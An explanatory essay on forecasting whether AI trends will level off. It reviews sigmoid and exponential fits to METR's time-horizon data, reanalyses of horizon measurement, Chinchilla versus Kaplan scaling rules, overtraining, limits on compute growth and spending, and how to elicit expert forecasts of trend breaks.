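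Ge and colleagues took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted the three-quantity sigmoid to their raw horizons. The inflection point was 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27 square minutes, against 340 for METR's exponential, so the typical miss was about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential.

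The comparison favours the sigmoid, as its proposers acknowledge. They tested both curves on the same points they had used to fit them, and the sigmoid has one more parameter. They also scored METR's exponential on its error in raw minutes, although METR had fitted it to the logarithms of those minutes. A fit to raw minutes depends mostly on the five models from 2025. They give no confidence interval for the date of the inflection.

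The paper doesn't state the ceiling, but its numbers imply an upper bound. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed June inflection, with a horizon of 137 minutes. The curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection and rises afterward, so if it passes through GPT-5, the ceiling is under 274 minutes, or about four and a half hours. The curve may miss GPT-5, but with a mean squared error of 27 over 15 models, it can't miss any model by more than about 20 minutes. Even with a miss that large, the ceiling is at most about 5.2 hours.

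### Two sigmoids multiplied

A single S has no explanation behind it, so Ge and colleagues also built a model of why growth might look exponential and then stop. They split capability into what a base model can do and what reasoning training adds:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here b is the base capability and r is the reasoning capability. Each follows its own sigmoid over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. For models without reasoning, r is zero. Because the two multiply, rapid growth in one can hide the levelling-off of the other.

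They proved a theorem about a simplified version, a product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection, the product grows at k times the rate of a single component. Each inflection then removes about one component's contribution to growth, and after the last one the product is flat. This supports the claim that progress ends if no new technology comes along. But growth in the simplified version can only slow down, so it can't reproduce METR's trend, which got steeper in 2024. Growth can speed up in the fitted version because reasoning switches on partway through.

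The fit put the inflection point for base capability at 21 November 2024 and the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026, four months after the preprint appeared. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flatten.

The researchers also tried exponentials and splines (flexible curves made of joined pieces) in place of the two sigmoids, and scored everything on raw horizons:

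| Curve | What the fit was trying to match | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Raw horizons | 27 |
| Product of sigmoids | Successes and failures on tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Product of splines | Successes and failures on tasks | 512 |
| Product of exponentials | Successes and failures on tasks | 2,875 |

The product of exponentials in the bottom row has eight times the error of METR's single exponential. With γ₂ close to zero, the product is nearly a single exponential too, so it could not do much worse than METR's if both had been fitted to the same target. Most of the gap must therefore come from the different targets, and the same could be true of the gap between the sigmoids and the exponentials.

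This model also implies a ceiling. Each sigmoid has reached at least half its maximum by 6 June 2026, so neither factor can more than double after that, and the horizon can grow less than fourfold. Extrapolating from GPT-5 with METR's seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of roughly 6 hours on that date. The ceiling is therefore below about 25 hours, and nearer 12 if base models had almost finished improving by then.

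The paper's stated goal was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to offer a rigorous forecast. It later became a position paper at ICML, a machine learning conference. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say the data alone can't rule out either view. But they published dates and curves that forecasters can check.

### What the measurements did next

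Evidence against the single sigmoid was available before the preprint came out. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results on 19 December 2025, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about five hours. The preprint is dated 9 February 2026, but its data end with the model before Claude Opus 4.5.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, reports an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that interval is slightly above the highest ceiling the sigmoid allows.

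| Date | Measured 50% horizon | Seven-month doubling from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (GPT-5) | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | about 5 hours | 3.2 hours |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | about 12 hours | 4.1 hours |
| November 2026 (best public models) | up to 27 hours | 10.5 hours |

In the last measurement, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated that the current doubling time was about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR, 20 November 2026).

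The exponential in the right-hand column also did badly. Ge and colleagues were right that METR's seven-month trend was fragile, but it broke because growth sped up. Their product of sigmoids, which tracked that exponential until July, was about three times too low by February, and November's 27 hours is above the highest ceiling it implies.

These readings aren't equally reliable. Cotra notes that METR's suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human completion times for long tasks are more often guesses. Opus 4.6 nearly saturated the suite, which is why its interval spans a factor of 12. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A benchmark loses precision when it runs out of hard tasks, which is also when curves with different ceilings begin to separate.

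METR responded by writing harder tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the new suite adds tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. The 27-hour reading therefore comes from a different set of tasks than the older readings, so the rise from 12 to 27 hours is only approximate.

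The new tasks also show where the trend is weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure applies to tasks whose answers a program can check, which suit reinforcement learning best. Progress on work that is hard to score could level off, or never speed up, without affecting that figure.

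The doubling time looks steady over 2026. When METR moved to its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. That is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as in November. But a doubling time is an average over the fitted period, so it could still hide a slowdown that began in the autumn.

### Four trajectories, one past

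Moss (2026) published *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* in the same month as the sigmoid preprint. METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a trend to the estimates. Moss instead fitted everything at once, using a Bayesian model of the kind that examiners use to score tests. It gives every AI model an ability and every task a difficulty that depends partly on how long the task takes people. Moss let ability follow one of four paths over time: a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic, which speeds up; a power law, which can bend either way; and a saturating curve with a ceiling.

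All four paths fitted the data about equally well. Their scores for predicting data left out of the fit differed by about 6 points at most. But their forecasts are very different.

| Path of ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
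| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The dates are averages with wide ranges. The 95% interval for when the straight line reaches one month runs from March 2028 to May 2029.

This result weakens the case for the sigmoid's inflection date more than a rival estimate of the date would. If a curve with a ceiling and a curve that accelerates forever fit equally well, we can't determine the date of an inflection from the data. The result equally weakens the claim that METR's data prove acceleration. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the starting assumption.

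The four paths fit equally well partly because the main analysis used only the Time Horizon 1.1 data, which start around the bend of 2024. One of METR's researchers replied that earlier data went back to GPT-2. Moss added them, and the paths still fit about equally well, though a single smooth trend fit the bend poorly.

Using the straight-line fit, Moss estimated a recent doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. METR's later figure of 3.6 months is just outside that interval, which could mean that growth has sped up again. But Moss had already warned that the intervals were too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

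The exchange also showed how uncertain the horizons are. Moss distinguished between a task of average difficulty for its length and a randomly chosen task of that length. Some tasks are much harder than their length suggests, which lowers the chance of success on a random task. The two definitions give the same horizon at 50% success, but at 80% their horizons differ more than tenfold. For one recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's analysis gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 by the second, while METR had published 42. A statistician who works with METR preferred the second definition but got horizons about twice METR's. The statistician thought Moss's were low because the analysis mixed timed tasks with tasks whose human time was a guess.

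### Whether an hour means the same thing everywhere

All these fits assume that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that could only rise, and fitted its shape to the data.

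Difficulty for AIs rose almost in a straight line over most of the range of task lengths but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps and look identical on METR's chart. Their method beat the standard one on all 12 of their measures when tested on groups of related tasks held out of the fit. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era.

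The exponential trend still holds, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute it. When they rescaled their own ability estimates, which don't depend on human time having a constant meaning, the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's horizons therefore seem to measure ability well, even where they are inaccurate as measures of human time.

But the finding makes a future levelling-off harder to interpret. Forecasters get the time horizon by converting ability into human time, and nobody knows what the conversion looks like beyond about 30 hours. If difficulty rose twice as steeply there, steady progress in ability would produce a horizon growing at half its old rate on a logarithmic chart. That would look like the start of an S-curve, even though AI progress hadn't changed. If difficulty were flat there, the horizon would shoot up, also without any change in AI progress.

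The long tasks are also the ones with the weakest human data. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The statistician who answered Moss thought only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had real human times.

The blogger ErnestScribbler (November 2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, including the cases where people failed or nobody succeeded. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

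That is the expected result of an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number, which shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler names one that the public data can't test. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the human times for those tasks are too short, the horizons of the newest models are too low, and the true doubling time is shorter than the published one. So the recent growth rate is better supported than any particular horizon, and both are much better supported than any estimate of a ceiling.

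### A ceiling for parameter counts

A percentage score on a benchmark can't exceed 100, so a forecaster who fits a logistic curve to such scores can set the ceiling in advance and estimate only the rate and the midpoint. Parameter counts have no such limit, so the ceiling has to be estimated too. The fits below show the effect by fitting a logistic curve to the logarithms of the flagship models' sizes, and refitting it as each new group of models came out. They are illustrations, not published results.

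| Models in the fit | Fitted ceiling | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-3 (May 2020) | none | Growth slowed sharply |
| GPT-1 to PaLM (April 2022) | about 400 billion | GPT-4, at an estimated 1.8 trillion |
| GPT-1 to Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | about 580 billion | Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion |

In May 2020 the most recent step, from T5 to GPT-3, was also the steepest, so the best-fitting logistic curve had an infinite ceiling, which makes it an exponential. The fit showed no sign of the coming bend. After Gopher and PaLM came out, the fitted curve did level off, but its ceiling was little more than the average size of the models after the bend. The curve described the slowdown correctly, but the next flagship exceeded its ceiling more than fourfold.

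A logistic curve can't represent growth that slows and then continues at a lower rate, because its growth rate falls from its initial value to zero. A kinked line fits parameter counts after 2020 better because its second slope can be small without being zero. A logistic curve can still describe how growth levels off within one design, such as dense models trained on the pre-Chinchilla recipe, as long as the forecaster doesn't treat its ceiling as a limit on the next design.

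A forecaster can set the ceiling from a physical or economic limit if that limit can be worked out without the data on model size. Suppose a developer has the budget for at most 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run and follows the Chinchilla recipe of 20 tokens per parameter. The rule of thumb for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, then becomes 120 × parameters², so the largest compute-optimal dense model has about 2 trillion parameters. Because compute grows with the square of the parameter count, a tenfold error in the budget changes the ceiling by a factor of only 3.2.

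If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, this ceiling rises by 0.35 OOM a year, and a logistic curve with a fixed C is the wrong shape. The ceiling must also be based on whatever actually limits model size. Compute did not limit Llama 3 to 70 billion parameters, for example, because it used ten times as much as Llama 2 did at that size. For models that serve millions of users, the cost of running them is more likely to be the limit, and it applies to active parameters rather than total parameters.

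Even when there is good reason to expect a ceiling, its height is usually uncertain by a factor of several, so the forecaster should fit the curve with both a low and a high ceiling and report the date each one gives. At the open-weight models' recent pace of 0.42 OOM a year, a tenfold difference in the ceiling shifts the midpoint by 2.4 years.

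## Looking for causes that will bend a trend

A fitted curve levels off only after the data have started to. To see a bend sooner, a forecaster has to look at what produces the trend. Most AI trends come from a few inputs multiplied together, so on a logarithmic chart the slopes of the inputs add up to the slope of the trend. The forecaster can list the inputs, estimate how fast each is growing, and ask which of them can't keep growing.

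As a rule of thumb, training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so growth in parameters, in OOM a year, equals growth in compute minus growth in training tokens. The trend in parameter counts can therefore bend because compute growth slows or because developers start using more of their compute to train on more text. The formula uses active parameters, so this argument doesn't cover the total parameter counts of mixture-of-experts models.

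### Two rules for the best size

Kaplan and colleagues gave the older rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so with ten times the compute, the best model is about 5.4 times as large and trains on less than twice as much text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated the same exponent in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes on different amounts of text, then fixed the compute budget and varied the size, and finally fitted a formula for the error to all the runs. The exponents came out at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 120 × parameters², so

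best size = √(compute / 120)

GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, for which the formula gives about 50 billion parameters. It had 175 billion.

The table applies both rules to seven models. The compute figures come from Hoffmann and colleagues for Gopher, from the rule of thumb for GPT-3, and from Epoch AI for the rest. The 2020 column uses Kaplan's formula for how much text goes with a given amount of compute, extrapolated far beyond the models on which the OpenAI researchers measured it.

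| Model | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Best size, 2020 rule | Best size, 2022 rule | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 190 billion | 51 billion | 175 billion |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 290 billion | 69 billion | 280 billion |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 290 billion | 70 billion | 70 billion |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 370 billion | 82 billion | 70 billion |
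| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion | 180 billion | 180 billion |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 trillion | 260 billion | 70 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 trillion | 560 billion | 405 billion |

GPT-3 and Gopher are almost exactly as large as the 2020 rule recommends.

The 2020 rule was wrong mainly because of how OpenAI ran the experiments. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes a model's parameters. Developers lower it over the course of a run, and a model does best when this schedule ends at the same time as training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run and measured the error partway through. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made training on less text look less effective than it is, which helped produce the steep exponent. Many of the OpenAI models were also small, with under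 100 million parameters. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives much the same explanation.

In the 2020 paper itself, Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their rule increased training text so slowly that large models would eventually overfit, fitting the training text better than new text. Their separate formula for avoiding this calls for about 1 trillion tokens for a model of GPT-3's size, over three times what OpenAI used. They concluded that their scaling laws must break down at some larger scale, but couldn't say where because the answer was very sensitive to the exponents. A careful reader in 2020 could have expected the recipe to change without knowing when.

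### A small change of slope

Multiplying compute's annual growth in OOM by a rule's exponent gives the annual growth in parameters. Compute that grows 5x a year gains 0.70 OOM a year. The 2020 rule multiplies this by 0.73, which gives 0.51 OOM, or 3.2x a year. The 2022 rule multiplies it by 0.5, which gives 0.35 OOM, or 2.2x a year. Switching from the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule slows parameter growth by 0.16 OOM a year. It also causes a one-time drop in parameter count, by a factor of about 3.5 at GPT-3's compute.

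Growth among the flagship models fell from 1.6 orders of magnitude a year to almost zero, and the change in slope from the new rule accounts for only about a tenth of that slowdown. At the rate of growth that led to GPT-3, developers would have made up the one-time drop in four months.

The 2020 rule can't account for the climb either, unless compute was growing about 160-fold a year. OpenAI sustained roughly that rate for two years only because its first model was tiny. Compute for language models as a group was growing about tenfold a year, which under the rule gives parameter growth of only 0.73 OOM a year.

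The June 2020 bend in language models' compute fits the flattening in parameter counts that began before the Chinchilla paper. Gopher used only 1.8 times GPT-3's compute, 19 months later. Under the 2020 rule, that much compute calls for a model 1.6 times as large, which is the size Gopher was, so DeepMind hadn't changed the recipe. The Chinchilla paper notes that the biggest dense model of the period, the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG, was only about three times the size of GPT-3 after two years, and that most large models still trained on about 300 billion tokens. With the amount of text fixed, parameters could grow only as fast as compute, and compute growth had slowed.

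The usual explanation, that compute-optimal training slowed parameter growth, works much better after March 2022. Llama 3.1 405B used 66 times Gopher's compute but had only 1.4 times as many parameters. Under the 2022 rule, the best model size grows with the square root of compute, so 66 times the compute raises it about 8 times. Switching from Gopher's recipe to the new one divides that increase by 4, and Meta then chose a model 1.4 times smaller than the rule's optimum. Under the 2020 rule, the best size for the same compute would have been more than 6 trillion parameters.

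So the paper explains why the largest open dense models stayed in the hundreds of billions of parameters until 2024, but not why the climb ended in 2020. Whether the paper also contributed to the drop after GPT-4 depends on how OpenAI trained GPT-4, which the company has not disclosed.

The 2022 rule would also have forecast well. A forecaster who started from Gopher's compute in March 2022, assumed fivefold growth a year and scaled model size with the square root of compute would have predicted a best size of about 450 billion parameters for July 2024, close to Llama 3.1's 405 billion. The fivefold figure comes from later data, so a real forecast would probably have been somewhat worse. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that a trillion-parameter model was unlikely to be the best choice for anyone with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have since passed a trillion parameters with less compute,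 but with mixture-of-experts models, which leave most of their parameters unused for any given token.

### The faulty fit

The third method in the Chinchilla paper produced the formula that later researchers used most, and it contained an error. The formula is

error = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

E is the error that remains however large the model and its training text are. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the text grows. The model size that minimises the total for a given amount of compute grows as compute to the power β / (α + β).

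In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart and refitted the formula. They found that the published version fitted the data badly. It also implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20, the ratio the other two methods supported.

There were two causes. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to throw off predictions at 100 billion tokens. DeepMind's researchers had also averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop before it reached the best fit. One of the researchers confirmed this.

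The same mistake made the published confidence interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that tight would take about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had done fewer than 500. A forecaster can check any published fit this way, because the width of an interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of data points.

| | Published fit | Corrected fit | 20 tokens per parameter |
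|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Best size for GPT-3's compute | 31 billion | 53 billion | 51 billion |
| One-time drop from 175 billion | 5.7 times | 3.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Slowdown from the 2020 rule, OOM a year | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The correction barely changes the calculation for parameter counts, because the 20-token rule never depended on the faulty fit. Two other groups also found that model size and training text should grow roughly in proportion, though one found that better text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter.

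The correction does affect work on models that developers deliberately train past the compute-optimal point, because that work needs the full formula. Besiroglu and colleagues list several studies that relied on the formula as first published, including some of Epoch AI's own.

### Why developers went smaller still

A developer who expects many users can save money by training a model smaller than the compute-optimal size on more text, which is called overtraining. The corrected formula shows how far this can go. Take a model like Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and look for smaller models with the same error:

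| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3 times |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 5.2 times |

Halving a model's size by overtraining it takes 30% more training compute and halves the compute needed to serve each token. This saves compute overall if serving the original model would have used more than about 60% as much compute as training it. Halving the size again takes four times as much training compute and eight times the text. So overtraining can shrink models a lot, but it can't keep shrinking them forever.

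Erdil says heavy overtraining began after ChatGPT and GPT-4, when demand far exceeded what companies had expected. In Epoch AI's table, tokens per parameter rose from 29 for Llama 2 70B to 214 for Llama 3 70B and 235 for Mistral Large 2. The mixture-of-experts models had even higher ratios, with 400 tokens per active parameter for DeepSeek-V3 and 484 for Kimi K2.

Scaling laws did not predict this. A forecaster would have had to predict a consumer product's success and then work out that it would change the best model size.

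Erdil names three other causes. The first is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, for instance on text the larger one wrote. Erdil thinks both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably made this way. The second is reasoning models, which may write ten reasoning tokens for every token the user sees, making a small, fast model more valuable. The third is synthetic data, which takes compute to generate. The rule of thumb includes only the compute used to train on each token, so a developer who uses a lot of compute to generate each token can increase total compute without making the model larger.

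These causes are hard to separate because they all began to matter between 2023 and 2025 and all made models smaller. But Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because developers can switch from the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule only once, the surge in demand was unusually fast, and better chips make larger models cheaper to serve.

Serving costs also suggest a rough upper limit on model size. Erdil estimated that 2024 hardware could serve a 100-trillion-parameter model at 10 to 20 tokens a second for about $3,000 per million output tokens. That is close to the cost of hiring a person, so Erdil guessed that most customers would be better served by models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reason for longer. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is within that range.

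### When a part outgrows the whole

Language models caught up with other AI systems because their compute was growing faster than the largest training runs. Several limits now in view work in the same way. An input that is part of some larger total can grow faster than the total only until it has used most of it, and after that it can grow no faster than the total does. The date is easy to estimate:

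years left = log₁₀(total / part) ÷ (growth of part − growth of total)

Both growth rates are in OOM a year.

| Part | Total | Expected meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for reinforcement learning | All training compute | about 2026 |
| Length of training runs | Longest run worth doing, about 9 months | May 2027 (August 2025 to September 2029) |
| Compute held by OpenAI and Anthropic | The world's AI compute | 2029 to 2031 |

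OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 with ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, estimates that reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a comparable model. The largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, about 2.2 orders of magnitude more. If reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every four months, it would close that gap in about a year, and its growth would then have to slow to that of total compute, around 4 times a year. This estimate assumes that DeepSeek's figures are a fair guide to OpenAI's, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

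**Training time.** Developers have increased compute partly by training for longer. In *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, Epoch AI found from data on 38 models that the training time of leading language models had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Chips and algorithms keep improving during a run, so beyond some length the developer would do better to wait and start later with better ones. Epoch AI estimated that length at 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

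If run length stops growing and everything else continues, compute growth falls from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times. That is a slowdown of 0.15 OOM a year, which under the 2022 rule slows the growth of parameter counts by only 0.07 OOM a year. With six new frontier models a year and ordinary scatter, a break test would need two to three years to detect the change in compute. A forecaster who knows the cause can expect the slowdown in 2027 but might not see it in the data until 2029 or 2030. Developers could offset the slowdown by using more chips per run.

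**Share of the world's chips.** In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Because its chips also improved, its compute grew about fourfold each year, while the world's stock tripled.

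If two companies hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they would hold about 80% within five years. This may happen sooner. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that new capacity has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If the total stock settles at that pace, the two companies would reach 80% in about three years. Their compute growth would then slow from about 4x a year to 2.5x, a difference of 0.2 OOM a year, unless chip production grew much faster.

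### The spending slowdown that did not come

Limits on money and construction are harder to date. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) starts from the premise that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They pay for one step, wait to see what it earns, then decide on the next. The wait gets longer as the steps get bigger. Renting chips takes almost no time, buying them takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five.

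The article's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait for it. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 after allowing for the longer waits. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues instead that compute, investment, data and energy could all keep growing on trend until the end of the decade.

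So far spending has sped up. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is roughly tripling each year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The argument depended on feedback being slow, but it was fast. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, so investors did not have to wait years to learn whether the last step had paid off. The companies also avoided part of the construction delay by renting existing chips, as when Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. But renting uses up the world's spare chips, so lead times may matter more once the frontier companies have taken most of them.

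A shortage of chips has already interrupted one trend. Each main GPT model used to take about 100 times the compute of the one before. To continue that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, the initial training on text. Josh You estimates that this takes at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, according to Transformer. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, but it needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. It instead released a reasoning model with less pretraining.

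The arithmetic could have been done in advance. A hundredfold increase every two years requires compute to grow tenfold each year, which no company was achieving. A hundredfold increase every three years requires about fivefold annual growth, which is ambitious but possible. In the same article, You expected no pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

### From compute to capabilities

A slowdown in compute matters to most forecasters only if it also slows what models can do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how it would do so, in three steps:

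1. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute.
3. Both inputs therefore grow in proportion to compute. If horizons and compute have each grown at a steady rate, the growth rate of one is a constant times the growth rate of the other, and halving compute growth halves horizon growth.

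The researchers tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose developers varied the compute but kept the algorithms the same. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after they adjusted for models that were not compute-optimal. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. The researchers did not consider this decisive.

Under OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, the forecast date for a one-month time horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the date was seven years later than the trend implied. The delay is longer at 80% because models reach a one-month horizon later at that success rate, so more of the growth happens after the slowdown.

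Horizons have not grown in constant proportion to compute. In the older data they doubled every seven months, or 0.5 OOM a year, which is close to the growth of compute. They now grow about 1 OOM a year, while compute at a company like OpenAI grows about 0.6 OOM a year. If the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 is comparable with the older measurements, a horizon of one working month is 2.6 doublings away. At the old seven-month pace, models would reach it in mid-2028. The doubling time would have to lengthen to more than two years to delay it until 2033.

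### The slowdown predicted for 2026

In early 2026, one forecaster used the limit on reinforcement learning to predict when growth in time horizons would slow. The forecaster argued that horizons had grown faster since 2024 because companies were rapidly increasing compute for reinforcement learning from a low base. Once this compute made up a sizeable part of their spending, the forecaster expected growth to return to the seven-month doubling time, with the slowdown starting in 2026 and ending in 2027. The new evidence for the faster trend came from METR's January update to its task suite, but METR (2026) cautioned that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

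The slowdown had not appeared by late November. Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The prediction could still come true in 2027, but the part about 2026 looks wrong.

The most likely reason is that the calculation left out the work of AI systems on AI research. It included only compute for reinforcement learning and compute for everything else. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of horizons somewhat, but that AI would probably automate a substantial amount of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons have now reached that range.

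METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports this explanation. According to the blogger Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

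Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that only compute limits research, so extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. An appendix adds research labour as a second input, and a fast-growing supply of AI researchers could then partly make up for slower compute growth. The size of this effect depends on labour's share in producing new ideas, which the paper does not estimate.

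## Asking experts

A developer's staff can see some of the causes of a bend long before anyone else. They know the size of the next model months before its release, as well as what it costs to run, how many chips are on order and whether the last big training run disappointed. In early 2023, OpenAI's staff knew how big GPT-4 was and could see demand for ChatGPT climbing. Those facts were the best available clues that models were about to shrink, and outsiders could see only the rising demand.

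### Writing the question

A forecaster who asks an expert only for a best guess can miss a bend that the expert half expects. Suppose an expert sees a 40% chance that growth in training compute will halve and a 60% chance that it will carry on. The expert's median forecast is the unbroken trend, which is also the answer of someone who has ruled out a bend. An average is no better, since it gives an in-between rate that the expert doesn't expect in either case. Three separate questions get the information out:

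1. Will the growth rate change by at least a stated amount before a stated date?
2. If it does, when?
3. If it does, what will the new rate be?

Multiplying an expert's answers gives the chance of a bend in a particular year. If an expert gives a 40% chance of a bend by the end of 2028, and a 25% chance that such a bend would come in 2027, the chance of a bend in 2027 is 10%.

Each question also needs a stated measure. "Model size" could mean total or active parameters, and published or estimated counts. "Time horizon" is even more ambiguous, and two experts could give answers that differ fortyfold and both be right. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures OpenAI and Google had released on their internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.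 Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the company figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The question should also state the starting value. In December 2024 Cotra answered a survey by the forecasting group Sage and predicted that AI companies' annualised revenue (December's revenue times twelve) would grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion in a year. Sage put the actual figure at $30.5 billion. A friend of Cotra's later estimated that the starting value was about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth factor to that baseline gives $24 billion, so the low baseline may explain about half the error.

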